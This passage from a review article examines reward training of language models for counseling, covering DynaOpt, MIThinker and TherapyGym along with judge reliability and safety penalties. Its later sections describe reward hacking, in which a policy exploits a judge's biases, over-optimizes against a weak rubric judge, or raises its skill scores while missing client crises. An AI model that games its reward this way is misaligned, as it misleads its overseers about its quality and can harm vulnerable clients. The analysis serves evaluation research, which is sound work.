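- coherence, from a classifier that had learned to tell genuine pairs of client statement and reply from randomly matched ones.

The training rule, *k*-self-critical sequence training, compares the model's replies with one another. For each client statement the model writes ten replies, and the average reward of the ten serves as the standard. Replies that beat the average become more probable and the others less so. If three replies earned 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, training would encourage the first, discourage the last and leave the middle one about where it was. In symbols, training minimizes

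L = (1/k) Σⱼ (R̄ − Rⱼ) log p_θ(yⱼ | c) + β KL(p_θ ‖ p₀),

where c is the client's statement, yⱼ is one of the k replies, Rⱼ is its reward, R̄ is the average reward, and p_θ is the policy. The last term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model, p₀, and β (here 0.05) sets how much that movement costs. (Min and colleagues print a minus sign before this term, which would reward drift. The method they describe needs a plus.)

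The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It doesn't correct mistakes the supervised model already makes, because the penalty doesn't apply to repeating them. The comparison with the average has a similar problem, because if all ten replies misunderstand the client, training still reinforces whichever scores best.

The main contribution of the study is a way of combining the three rewards. A developer could give them equal weights, but the best mixture may change during training. Min and colleagues adjusted it with a bandit, an algorithm for repeatedly choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown, named after slot machines. Every ten training steps, the bandit in their method, DynaOpt, chooses to raise the weight of one of the three rewards or to leave all three alone. With γ = 0.07, the weight of a chosen reward i changes by

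wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(γ / (K pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the probability with which the bandit picked that option and K is the number of options. If all four options are equally likely, the weight rises by about 7% before the weights are rescaled. The policy then trains for ten steps on the new mixture and writes replies to a separate set of client statements. If the three rewards have risen there in total, the bandit becomes more likely to make the same choice again. A variant, C-DynaOpt, also takes the current weights and average rewards into account when it chooses.

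The table gives PAIR's average score for each method's replies, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Use of the three rewards | Reflection score | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | none | 68.46 | |
| Round | one at a time, in fixed rotation | 65.03 | −5.02% |
| DORB | one at a time, chosen by a bandit | 66.39 | −3.03% |
| Uniform | all at once, with equal weights | 71.53 | +4.48% |
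| C-DynaOpt | all at once, weights set by a bandit that uses context | 72.66 | +6.14% |
| DynaOpt | all at once, weights set by a bandit | 73.80 | +7.80% |

DORB and Round had the largest gains in fluency, at 9.5% and 11.4%, but they made the reflection score worse even though it was also one of their training rewards. Both train on one reward at a time, so reflections can deteriorate without penalty while the reward is for fluency. Combining the rewards avoids this and accounts for much of DynaOpt's advantage. DynaOpt beat equal weights by 2.3 points, not much more than the variation between runs of the same method.

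Two measures that were not part of the reward got worse. Word-pair diversity fell by less than 1% for every method. Edit rate, which measures how far a reply departs from the client's words, fell by 5% to 9%, so the trained models repeated the client somewhat more than the supervised model did. Some repetition is normal in a simple reflection, but Min and colleagues included the measure because they wanted to avoid parroting.

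### What the experts thought of the reflections

Min and colleagues also asked two MI experts to rate 100 replies sampled from four of the methods. They gave 0 for a non-reflection, 1 for a simple reflection and 2 for a complex one. These ratings were rescaled to 0–100, so a simple reflection scores 50. The figures below come from a single training run, so PAIR's scores differ slightly from the averages above.

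| Method | PAIR's score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| DORB | 64.16 | 25.30 |
| Uniform | 69.44 | 28.29 |
| DynaOpt | 73.50 | 32.10 |
| C-DynaOpt | 74.10 | 29.93 |

The 41-point gap between PAIR's average of 73.50 and the experts' 32.10 doesn't measure how much PAIR overrates replies. PAIR learned to rank replies, so its scores have no fixed meaning on the experts' scale, and even a simple reflection can score above 0.7. But the experts' average is low even on their own scale, where DynaOpt's replies earned 0.64 out of 2, less than a simple reflection. At least 36% of the experts' ratings must have been 0, plus one more 0 for every 2 they gave. Yet DynaOpt's average PAIR score falls in the range, 0.7 and up, that Min and colleagues counted as complex reflections when they checked PAIR against an instructor's labels for students' replies.

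The instructions let a reply count as a complex reflection if it offered "new perspectives and information", which the MITI would code as something else, so an unusually strict definition can't explain the low ratings. The experts may still have applied the instructions harshly, and they did not rate any human-written reflections for comparison.

The experts' ratings and the PAIR scores ranked the methods in nearly the same order. Both put DORB last and equal weights third, and they differed only on which version of DynaOpt was better. This is some evidence that a higher PAIR score means a better reflection. However, only about seven points separate the experts' highest and lowest ratings, and with 100 replies some of that gap could be chance. The experts didn't rate the supervised model, so the 7.80% gain over supervised training is only in PAIR score, and experts might have found a smaller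 improvement or none.

One of the study's examples shows how a reply can look like a reflection and be wrong. A teenager writes that the whole family needs therapy, that the parents refuse to do anything about it, and that the teenager is tired of this and wants a way out. The model trained with DORB replies that "Your parents are fed up" with the teenager's lack of action. The reply is a fluent statement about feelings, with no question or advice, but it reverses who is frustrated with whom. The teenager might reasonably conclude that the counselor had taken the parents' side.

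The other models did only slightly better. The equal-weights version has the parents telling the teenager that the family needs therapy, which is again backwards. DynaOpt's reply is about getting help for the entire family, when the question was whether the teenager could do something alone. C-DynaOpt's reply is accurate but adds almost nothing to the client's own words. A human expert wrote that the teenager was frustrated by the parents' hesitation and wondered how to address these concerns alone.

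None of the three rewards was likely to catch the reversal. The sentence is fluent and about the teenager's family, while the coherence classifier had learned to reject replies meant for other clients. PAIR's mismatched examples were random in the same way. In a single run, DORB had the highest coherence score of the four methods, at 86.86, but the experts gave it 62.79. The bandit couldn't help by reweighting the three scores, because all of them lacked the necessary information.

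PAIR resists some ways of inflating its scores. Before giving it to students, Min and colleagues tested whether a stock opening such as "it sounds like" would raise the score of a poor reply, and it did in only 3% of 315 cases. They also tested long non-reflections, paraphrases and typing errors. They did not test replies that swapped the people involved or attributed the wrong feeling to the client, although a fluent model can easily make either mistake. A developer could create such examples with little effort by replacing "you" with "your parents" in good reflections, then train the scorer to rank them at the bottom.

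### Larger models and the need for a reward

T5-base is very small by current standards, which probably explains many of these errors. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Reflect?*, Başar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted three larger models to write reflections, without any reward training. 184 people without MI expertise rated these reflections alongside what human therapists had said at the same point in the conversation. GPT-4's reflections got positive ratings more often than negative ones for appropriateness, specificity, naturalness and engagement, while ratings of the human reflections were more evenly spread.

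The comparison may be slightly unfair to the therapists, because their reflections were transcribed speech with false starts, while the models wrote tidy prose. The criteria also don't rule out the teenager's problem. Raters counted a reply as specific if it contained elements of what the client had just said, so a reversed reflection would count. Başar and colleagues concluded that the models could produce reflections comparable to those of therapists, but that the content of the models' reflections still had significant problems.

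Rewarding a model for writing reflections helps less if it can already write passable ones when prompted. Such a model may still ask far too many questions. In the experiments described next, GPT-4o with a plain counseling prompt made only 0.28 reflections for every question. Deciding when to reflect, when to ask and when to give information is harder to teach than writing a reflection.

### Rewarding the reasoning before the reply

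*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) puts the reward on that decision. Its policy is a small model, with about three billion parameters, that writes a private note in the counselor's voice before each reply. In the note, the model estimates the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotion and trust, and chooses one of eight strategies, such as an open question, a simple reflection or advice. A larger model, GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, then uses the note and the conversation to write the reply.

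Counselors don't usually record such thoughts, so Yang and colleagues had a language model reconstruct them from 110 demonstration sessions of good MI. For each counselor reply, the model wrote notes that would have led to it. The researchers kept a note if GPT-4o's reply was closer to the counselor's actual words with the note than without it. Otherwise the model revised the note, up to five times. This produced about 31,000 reference notes. The researchers first trained the small model to imitate these notes, then used reinforcement learning with a rule that, like DynaOpt's, compares several attempts at the same task.

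The reward for a note has three parts, each worth at most 1:

- format: 1 if the note covers everything it should, and otherwise 0;
- alignment: the share of six items on which the note agrees with the reference note, namely the strategy and the five judgments about the client;
- reasonableness: a score from a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences.

Suppose a complete note gets four of the five judgments right, picks a different strategy from the reference, and has a reasonableness score of 0.6. It earns 1 + 4/6 + 0.6, or about 2.27. With the matching strategy, it would earn about 2.43.

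Yang and colleagues used session-level fidelity measures (the reflection-to-question ratio, the percentage of complex reflections and the MITI's global scales) only to evaluate the finished system, not to compute this reward. The reward does include strategy labels, which are fidelity codes, but the label is only one of the six alignment items, and it is rewarded for matching what a good counselor did at that moment. If the reference counselors used complex reflections in three turns out of ten, a policy that used one every time would match their strategy in only three turns out of ten, whereas a reward that counted complex reflections would give the same policy the maximum score.

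Yang and colleagues tested the system by having it counsel simulated clients. A classifier labeled the replies. The last column gives the same measures for human counselors in good demonstration sessions.

| Measure | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o with supervised notes | GPT-4o with notes after reinforcement learning | Good human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
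| Complex reflections, share of reflections | 18.9% | 74.1% | 63.1% | 51.4% |
| Open questions, share of questions | 91.7% | 82.3% | 72.1% | 52.1% |
| MI-consistent replies | 84.3% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 82.4% |
| Counselor's share of the talking | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.1% | 53.4% |

Most of the improvement in the reflection-to-question ratio came from supervised training, and reinforcement learning added only 0.06. Reinforcement learning had more effect on the mix of replies. The shares of complex reflections and open questions each fell by about ten percentage points, toward the human figures. Results with Llama 3 70B followed the same pattern. The drop in complex reflections, from 74.1% to 63.1%, brought the share closer to that of skilled counselors and kept it above the MITI's 50% level for good practice. A developer who assumed that more complex reflections are always better would have read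 this drop as a failure. The share of MI-consistent replies, however, rose further above the human figure.

### What keeping the codes out of the reward achieves

The clearest benefit of leaving a measure out of the reward is that developers learn something new when they evaluate with it. DynaOpt was trained to raise PAIR's score, so a rise in that score mainly shows that the training worked. PARTNER's empathy gains are limited as evidence for the same reason, except for those found in human comparisons. MIThinker was not trained to reach any particular share of complex reflections, so a change in that share is better evidence about how it counsels.

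The evidence is still not fully independent. The human benchmark comes from the same collection of demonstrations as the training data, so a model that imitated them well would approach the benchmark whether or not it understood its clients. GPT-4o wrote the replies, played the simulated clients and rated the finished sessions, so any blind spot it has could affect all three. The classifier that assigned the codes was just over 70% accurate, which makes a change of 0.06 in a ratio hard to interpret.

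The GPT-4o version came close to the human mix of questions and reflections, but its global ratings were much weaker. After reinforcement learning, it scored 3.14 for Cultivating Change Talk, 3.07 for Softening Sustain Talk, 3.17 for Partnership and 3.11 for Empathy. These scores are 0.8 to 1.1 points below those of good human sessions on a five-point scale, although Yang and colleagues describe them as comparable. The mean of Partnership and Empathy is 3.14, below the MITI threshold of 3.5 for "fair". Reinforcement learning raised each global rating by less than 0.1.

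Several strategies may be reasonable at the same point in a session, but the system earns the alignment reward only for the one in the reference note. When Yang and colleagues gave the trained system real conversations from the demonstrations, its strategy matched the counselor's 43% of the time, though some of its other choices were presumably reasonable too.

The reference notes can also be wrong. Experts checked a sample and judged 71% to 79% of its statements about the client accurate, depending on the kind of statement. The model earns the same reward for agreeing with a wrong reference as for agreeing with a correct one. The trained model's notes were about as accurate as the references, with no statistically significant difference.

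Because the reward scores only the note, the policy can't raise it by padding a reply with phrases that a scorer will label as reflections. But a bad reply after a good note doesn't lower the reward either, and the policy could still learn to write notes that merely sound reasonable. In one case, experts preferred a general-purpose model's reasoning to MIThinker's, which seemed too focused on moving the client to the next stage of change. MIThinker's note had the right format and a recognizable MI strategy, but the other model's reasoning included a warning against pushing the client too hard.

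To keep the session measures separate, developers also have to avoid using them to choose which model to release. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best reflection-to-question ratio, they have selected for that ratio even though it was never part of the reward. They would then need another measure, or experts reading transcripts, to find out whether that version counsels better than the others.

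## What happens when whole sessions are rewarded?

Rewards for single replies can't credit a counselor for setting an agenda at the start of a session and keeping to it throughout. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) rewarded whole CBT sessions instead. This training raised a small model's clinician-rated skill from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the automated judge that supplied the reward gave nearly the same scores.

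### Simulated clients and ten-turn sessions

Each simulated client in TherapyGym has a profile written the way CBT therapists write up a case, with the person's history, core beliefs and coping habits, and a current situation that brings up particular thoughts and emotions. One describes a man who starts projects with excitement, loses confidence and abandons them. He believes he is worthless, is stuck on a website he is building, and looks for approval on social media. The model playing the client is prompted to hesitate, reveal deeper concerns gradually, and keep each message to three sentences.

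The profiles come from Patient-ψ, an earlier project that simulated clients for training therapists. It had only 106, so Huang and colleagues used a text-generation tool to expand the set to 13,093. When they rated 20 new profiles and 20 originals for plausibility, completeness and similar qualities, the new ones did at least as well. An annotator also correctly matched each of 40 conversations to one of ten profiles. The simulated clients evidently stay in character, but real clients might react to good and bad therapy quite differently than the simulated ones do.

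A session has ten turns, five from each side, which the researchers compare to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Its two-sentence instructions described it as a professional CBT therapist and asked it to be colloquial and concise, but did not tell it to set an agenda or assign homework.

### TherapyJudge and the skills it scores

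After the last turn, a judge reads the whole transcript. The judge, TherapyJudge, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, prompted with the CTRS rubric and examples of each skill. It scores the 11 skills from 0 to 6 and raises a safety flag if the therapist

- gave advice about medication;
- failed to address a crisis or imminent risk;
- failed to address abuse;
- failed to address severe functional impairment, such as a client who can no longer manage daily life.

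Two CBT practitioners rated 116 simulated sessions to validate the judge. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's averaged 0.56, where 1 means both ranked the sessions in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. In the first version of the study, Huang and colleagues report correlations of 0.67 for both collaboration and strategy, but only 0.30 for agenda setting.

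This correlation may overstate how well the judge ranks sessions during training. The 116 sessions came from several language models, some much stronger than others, so part of the 0.56 could come from telling strong models from weak ones. During training, the judge has to rank sessions that the same model held with the same client, which is probably harder. Similarly, the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were worse at picking the best of five replies than the better of two. *Mind Companion* (2026), a study of an animated therapy agent, reports much higher correlations between a judge and human raters, from 0.81 to 0.86, on understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration. But those raters were comparing the agent with human therapists, and a large gap between two kinds of response makes a high correlation easier to reach.

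The practitioners' own disagreements also limit what a judge can achieve. Both of them rated 23 of the sessions. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. Raters of human therapists have often done somewhat better, although the studies use different statistics:

- An early study of the scale, which Huang and colleagues cite, found a reliability of 0.59.
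- Trained consultants in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* reached 0.61 on 15 sessions. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a session scored at least 40 out of 66, the usual standard of competence in CBT trials.
- The team behind *Leveraging routine clinical materials and mobile technology to assess CBT fidelity* reports 0.79 to 0.84 from its earlier studies with the CTRS and a related scale.

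Ratings of a single skill are often less reliable than total scores. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a study of a similar CBT scale, raters agreed well on the total score but hardly at all on some items, such as how well the therapist summarized (0.12). To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues dropped the two skills on which their practitioners agreed least, guided discovery (0.23) and application of CBT techniques (0.35), and rewarded the other nine.

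The data hardly support such a sharp cut. When the researchers recalculated agreement, they got 0.36 for CBT techniques and 0.37 for interpersonal effectiveness, which they had kept. Both estimates had margins of error of more than 0.3 in either direction. The filter also removed two skills that are central to CBT. Experts also disagreed about CBT technique in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), where eight raters chose which CBT approach best suited each point in a conversation and agreed about as often as chance would predict.

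### What one safety violation costs

Huang and colleagues print the reward for a session *d* as

R(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(d) − Σⱼ λⱼ vⱼ(d),

where sᵢ is the score on skill *i* divided by 6, and vⱼ is 1 if the judge raised safety flag *j* and 0 otherwise. All nine weights wᵢ are 1, and all four penalties λⱼ are 0.1. Taken literally, the formula adds up the nine skills, so that a perfect session earns 9. The caption of the training plot, however, describes the reward as a weighted average, which would make a perfect session worth 1. The penalty means something very different in the two cases.

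| | Skills summed | Skills averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a perfect session | 9 | 1 |
| Value of one rating point on one skill | 0.167 | 0.0185 |
| Cost of one safety violation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rating points needed to make up for it | 0.6 | 5.4 |

If the skill scores are summed, a therapist who ignores a suicidal client can more than make up for it with one extra point for homework. If the scores are averaged, it takes six extra points across any of the nine skills.

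The researchers almost certainly used the average. The vertical axis of their training plot runs from 0 to 0.7, whereas a sum would have ended above 5. An average also fits their report that penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the reward negative early on and destabilized training. By the judge's scores, the untrained model averaged 0.16 for skill and committed 1.5 violations per session. With a penalty of 0.2 per violation, the averaged reward would be 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, while the summed reward would be 1.42 − 0.30 = 1.12.

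Heavy penalties are a more likely cause of trouble than negative rewards, because they let the safety flags outweigh everything else in the reward. With a penalty of 1.0, a single flag cancels the whole difference between the worst and best possible skill averages. A negative reward shouldn't cause trouble by itself, because the training method only compares sessions with one another.

The flags are also unreliable. Measured against the practitioners' labels, the judge caught 61 of 71 violations, but 68 of its 129 flags were false alarms. Huang and colleagues put its accuracy on safety at 99% in the first version of the study, but the counts in the revised version give 80%. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed violations. A policy trained on the judge's flags may learn to bring up risk more often than necessary, which is safer than bringing it up too rarely.

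### How GRPO compares sessions

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy holds four separate sessions with the same client. Each session then gets an advantage,

Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where Rₖ is the session's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the four rewards. As in DynaOpt's training, attempts that beat the average become more probable and the others less so, but here the advantage applies to every word the therapist wrote in the session.

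Here is a group with invented scores. In session B the therapist was the most skillful of the four but ignored a crisis.

| Session | Rating points (of 54) | Violations | Reward, averaged | Advantage | Reward, summed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 0 | 0.574 | +1.42 | 5.17 | +0.77 |
| B | 33 | 1 | 0.511 | +0.24 | 5.40 | +1.14 |
| C | 26 | 0 | 0.481 | −0.31 | 4.33 | −0.55 |
| D | 23 | 0 | 0.426 | −1.35 | 3.83 | −1.35 |

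The averaged rewards have a mean of 0.498 and a standard deviation of 0.0534, so session A's advantage is (0.574 − 0.498) ÷ 0.0534, or 1.42. Averaging puts session B well below A but still above the mean, so training slightly encourages even the reply that passed over the crisis. If the skills were summed instead, training would encourage session B the most of the four.

A fault that every session in the group shares has no effect on training. If all four therapists ignore the client's crisis, each loses 0.1, the mean also falls by 0.1, and the advantages stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in another field, where a group whose members mostly get the same score contributes almost nothing to training, however many of them are wrong. Shared faults were probably common in TherapyGym. The untrained model failed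 to address functional impairment in 80% of sessions. If the four sessions were independent, all of them would fail in 41% of groups, and the true figure is likely to be higher because they share a client. Homework would also have been slow to improve, because the untrained model almost never assigned any and there was usually no better session for training to favor.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when sessions score nearly the same. If three sessions earn 27 points, one earns 28, and none has a violation, the 28-point session gets an advantage of +1.73, more than any session in the table. It leads by only one point, and trained clinicians often differ by more than that on this scale. Such random errors should largely cancel out over many groups.

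*DeepSeekMath* also penalizes the policy for drifting from the model it started as, much as DynaOpt's training rule does. TherapyGym's objective has no such penalty and only limits the size of each update, so the policy can move further toward whatever the judge scores highly.

Because GRPO needs only relative scores, a judge could also compare sessions instead of rating each one. In *PsychePass* (2026), a judge picks the winner of each pair of simulated consultations in a tournament modeled on chess tournaments, and the researchers convert the results into training rewards.

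Huang and colleagues made 280 updates, using four sessions with each of 16 clients per update, for a total of 17,920 sessions. The main run took under four and a half hours and would cost about $700 at public prices, most of it in fees for the judge.

### What training on whole sessions achieved

The two practitioners then rated 20 sessions from the untrained model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The clients' profiles had not appeared in training. All scores below are on a 0-to-1 scale.

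| Skill | Clinicians, before | Clinicians, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Focus on key thoughts or behaviors | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
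| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **0.57** | **0.16** | **0.59** |

(The abstract still gives the clinicians' averages from the first version, 0.10 and 0.60.)

An average of 0.57 equals 3.4 out of 6 points per skill. The trained model came close to the standard for human therapists in CBT trials, which is 40 out of 66, or 0.61. The comparison is rough because that standard covers all 11 skills and a complete session with a real patient. The short sessions may matter less than expected. Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, had experienced therapists rate 15-minute samples of CBT on four items. Their ratings agreed well with experts' earlier scores on the full scale, with reliabilities of 0.71 to 0.88.

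These results are much better than those for reflections, where experts gave low marks to replies that PAIR had scored highly. A stronger judge probably explains some of the difference. The clinicians and the judge also used the same rubric, so their agreement suggests that the judge applies the CTRS roughly as clinicians do, but not that high-scoring sessions help people. The two clinicians were coauthors of the study, and although they rated blind, a model that mostly reassures is easy to tell from one that asks questions and sets exercises.

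The average rate of safety violations in the clinicians' ratings fell from 0.38 to 0.20. This average covers four types of violation, one of which had a rate of zero throughout because neither model gave advice about medication. Failures to address a crisis fell from 50% of sessions to 20%, and failures to address functional impairment fell from 80% to 40%. Failures to address abuse stayed at 20%. The judge's ratings showed a larger improvement, to an average of 0.13, which might mean that the policy had learned to meet the judge's safety standards somewhat better than the clinicians'. Huang and colleagues do not endorse using the model for therapy.

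Huang and colleagues also publish an example of the model's responses to the same client before and after training. The client says that talking about these fears makes their body recoil, as if they were about to get hurt again. The untrained model answers that the brain is remembering past pain. The trained model asks what thought comes up at that exact moment, and later suggests that the client try sitting with someone called Ivan for five minutes without talking, as an experiment for the week. This is recognizable CBT, and a rater could fairly credit it for pacing and homework. But the model doesn't ask in the example who hurt the client, or whether it was Ivan.

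### Other judges, another clinician and new clients

A policy trained on one judge's scores might learn that judge's peculiarities. To test this, Huang and colleagues had two other language models rate 30 sessions from before training and 30 from after. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.76 with o3-mini and from 0.31 to 0.79 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.19 to 0.59 with the original judge. All three scored the trained model higher, but their scores differed widely. For example, o3-mini gave the untrained model 0.88 for pacing, while the original judge gave it 0.19.

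A clinician who had not worked on TherapyGym rated ten sessions from each model, also blind. The average rating was 0.19 before training and 0.69 after. The clinician gave almost the same total to every session from the same model. Among the untrained model's ten sessions, the standard deviation was 0.012, less than one rating point out of 54. These ratings are good evidence that the models differ, but they can't show whether the judge ranks similar sessions correctly, which GRPO depends on.

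The gains also carried over to clients played by two simulators not used in training. In 20 sessions per model with each simulator, average skill across all 11 items rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with one simulator and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other. The policy therefore learned more than how to handle one simulated client. No real client took part in any of these tests, so it is unknown how a person in distress would respond to the policy.

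The two skills left out of the reward also improved. With the new simulators, guided discovery rose from below 0.10 to above 0.70, and application of CBT techniques rose from below 0.08 to 0.58 and 0.68. This suggests that the policy learned something broader than the nine rewarded items, but the evidence isn't strong because CBT skills overlap. If a rater can approximate the full scale from four items, as Alfonsson and colleagues found for a related scale, a policy that improves on nine items will tend to improve on the other two. The same judge also scores all 11 items in one pass, so a good general impression could raise every score. The two skills were left out because clinicians disagreed about them, so it's also hard to know what a high score on them means.

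### Better instructions achieve much of the gain

Huang and colleagues compared GRPO with three other ways of adapting the same model. The judge scored all of them.

| Method | What the model learns from | Nine rewarded skills | All 11 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Human therapists' replies in CBT transcripts | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | The best and worst of four sessions with each client | 0.342 | 0.308 |
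| Prompt optimization (GEPA) | Judge's feedback, used to rewrite the instructions | 0.493 | 0.470 |
| GRPO | Four new sessions with each client as training proceeds | 0.593 | 0.611 |

Prompt optimization doesn't change the model's weights, yet it achieved nearly three-quarters of GRPO's gain on the rewarded skills and did better on homework, at 0.34 against 0.17. The untrained model could apparently do much of what the CTRS measures but had never been told to. Larger models did well with even less help. In a separate test with the original two-sentence prompt and no reward training, o3-mini averaged 0.65 and DeepSeek R1 0.83. That test used different clients, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a developer who starts with a strong model and a detailed prompt should expect much less improvement than a rise from 0.15 to 0.57.

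DPO is the fairest comparison with GRPO because it used the same judge and reward and about the same number of judged sessions. All of DPO's sessions came from the untrained model, which hardly ever set an agenda, so even the best of four sessions seldom showed how to set one well. DPO's agenda score was 0.02, against 0.42 for GRPO. GRPO learns from sessions generated by the current policy, so they improve as the policy does. *DeepSeekMath* found a similar benefit in mathematics, where training on fresh attempts began to outperform training on old ones in the later stages.

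The low result for SFT is surprising, since the model was imitating human CBT therapists. The small model may have copied the style of spoken therapy badly, or the judge may underrate how human therapists talk. Huang and colleagues ran the judge on AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcripts of human counselors practicing MI. It separated the good sessions from the poor ones well, with averages of 0.41 and 0.13, but 0.41 is far below the 0.61 it gave the small trained model on the same 11 skills. MI doesn't require an agenda or homework, so low scores on those skills are expected. That can't explain the gap in understanding, where good human counselors scored 0.62 and the trained model 0.77. Either the four-billion-parameter model understands its clients better than skilled counselors do, or the judge scores tidy written prose higher than transcribed speech.

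### Two tests of gaming

The researchers tested whether CBT vocabulary alone could raise a score. In each of 320 sessions, they rewrote two or three of the therapist's turns to include stock CBT phrases, without trying to improve the therapy. The number of such phrases rose from 1.9 to 6.4 per session, but the average score went from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the same turns longer and smoother didn't raise the average either (0.227).

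The judge evidently does more than count keywords. But the researchers wrote these edits, and a policy that tries thousands of sessions can find tricks they did not think of, for instance using phrases that only resemble a skill. In their annotated examples, Huang and colleagues credit the trained model with checking what the client wants from the session when it writes "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support." This sounds like setting an agenda, but it doesn't ask the client anything.

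In the other test, they trained the model again without the safety penalty. The judge gave these scores:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Average violation rate | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Failed to address a crisis | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Failed to address functional impairment | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
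| Failed to address abuse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Skill rose almost as much without the penalty, but the violation rate also rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.43. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy gamed the skill reward in ways that made it less safe. But the increase amounts to one extra violation in every five sessions, which could easily be chance in a small sample. Training runs also seem to vary a good deal. A policy rewarded only for skill should end up at least as skillful as one that also has to avoid violations, but this one scored lower, mainly because it set fewer agendas.

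A simpler explanation is that the skill reward did not encourage the policy to become safer. None of the nine rewarded skills includes noticing that a client is in danger. The model trained without the penalty had the highest score of the three for understanding its clients, at 0.87, but it failed to address a crisis in 70% of its sessions. Any developer who uses the CTRS as a reward therefore needs a separate measure of safety, with a penalty large enough that a few extra rating points can't make up for a missed crisis.

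## How does a fidelity reward go wrong?

The table lists four ways a policy can raise its fidelity score without counseling any better. A more accurate scorer fully prevents only one of them.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a perfectly accurate scorer prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer mislabels replies | A confrontation counts as a simple reflection | Yes |
| A summary measure improves while no reply does | The counselor stops asking closed questions, and the reflection-to-question ratio doubles | No |
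| The reply has the right form but the wrong content or timing | A reflection gives the client's frustration to her parents | Only if the code covers accuracy and timing |
| Something the scheme doesn't code gets worse | The counselor sets a good agenda and passes over a crisis | No |

### Scoring errors become habits

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum of three parts,

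J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the quality the developer cares about, B is the judge's bias (toward long or confident answers, for example) and ε is random noise. As with coders' errors, the noise mostly cancels out, but a policy can exploit the bias by writing more of whatever the judge overrates. If quality and bias both rise at first and quality then stalls, the score goes on climbing and hides the change.

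Researchers call the later stage over-optimization. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training against a learned reward model past a certain point lowers the reward that a better, "gold" model would give, as *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rising score is error. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, and a judge marked each criterion in a written rubric as met or not met. Three stronger models marked the same answers but supplied no reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

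exploitation rate = new credits that all three stronger models reject ÷ all new credits,

with each criterion weighted by its importance in the rubric.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited only about 10%, which a developer might well accept in a judge. By the end of training, about two-thirds of its new credits were wrong. Some of the difference comes from selection, because newly credited criteria are more likely to be borderline cases. Still, a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to what it will reward during training.

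On HealthBench, a separate test of health conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrong credits into three kinds, each with a likely counterpart in counseling. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. On the CTRS's agenda item, a judge could easily give credit for specific target problems that the client never agreed to. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, which in counseling might be empathy that the counselor never expressed. In the remaining 29%, the answer was only on the right topic or made a related point. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in almost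 the same proportions.

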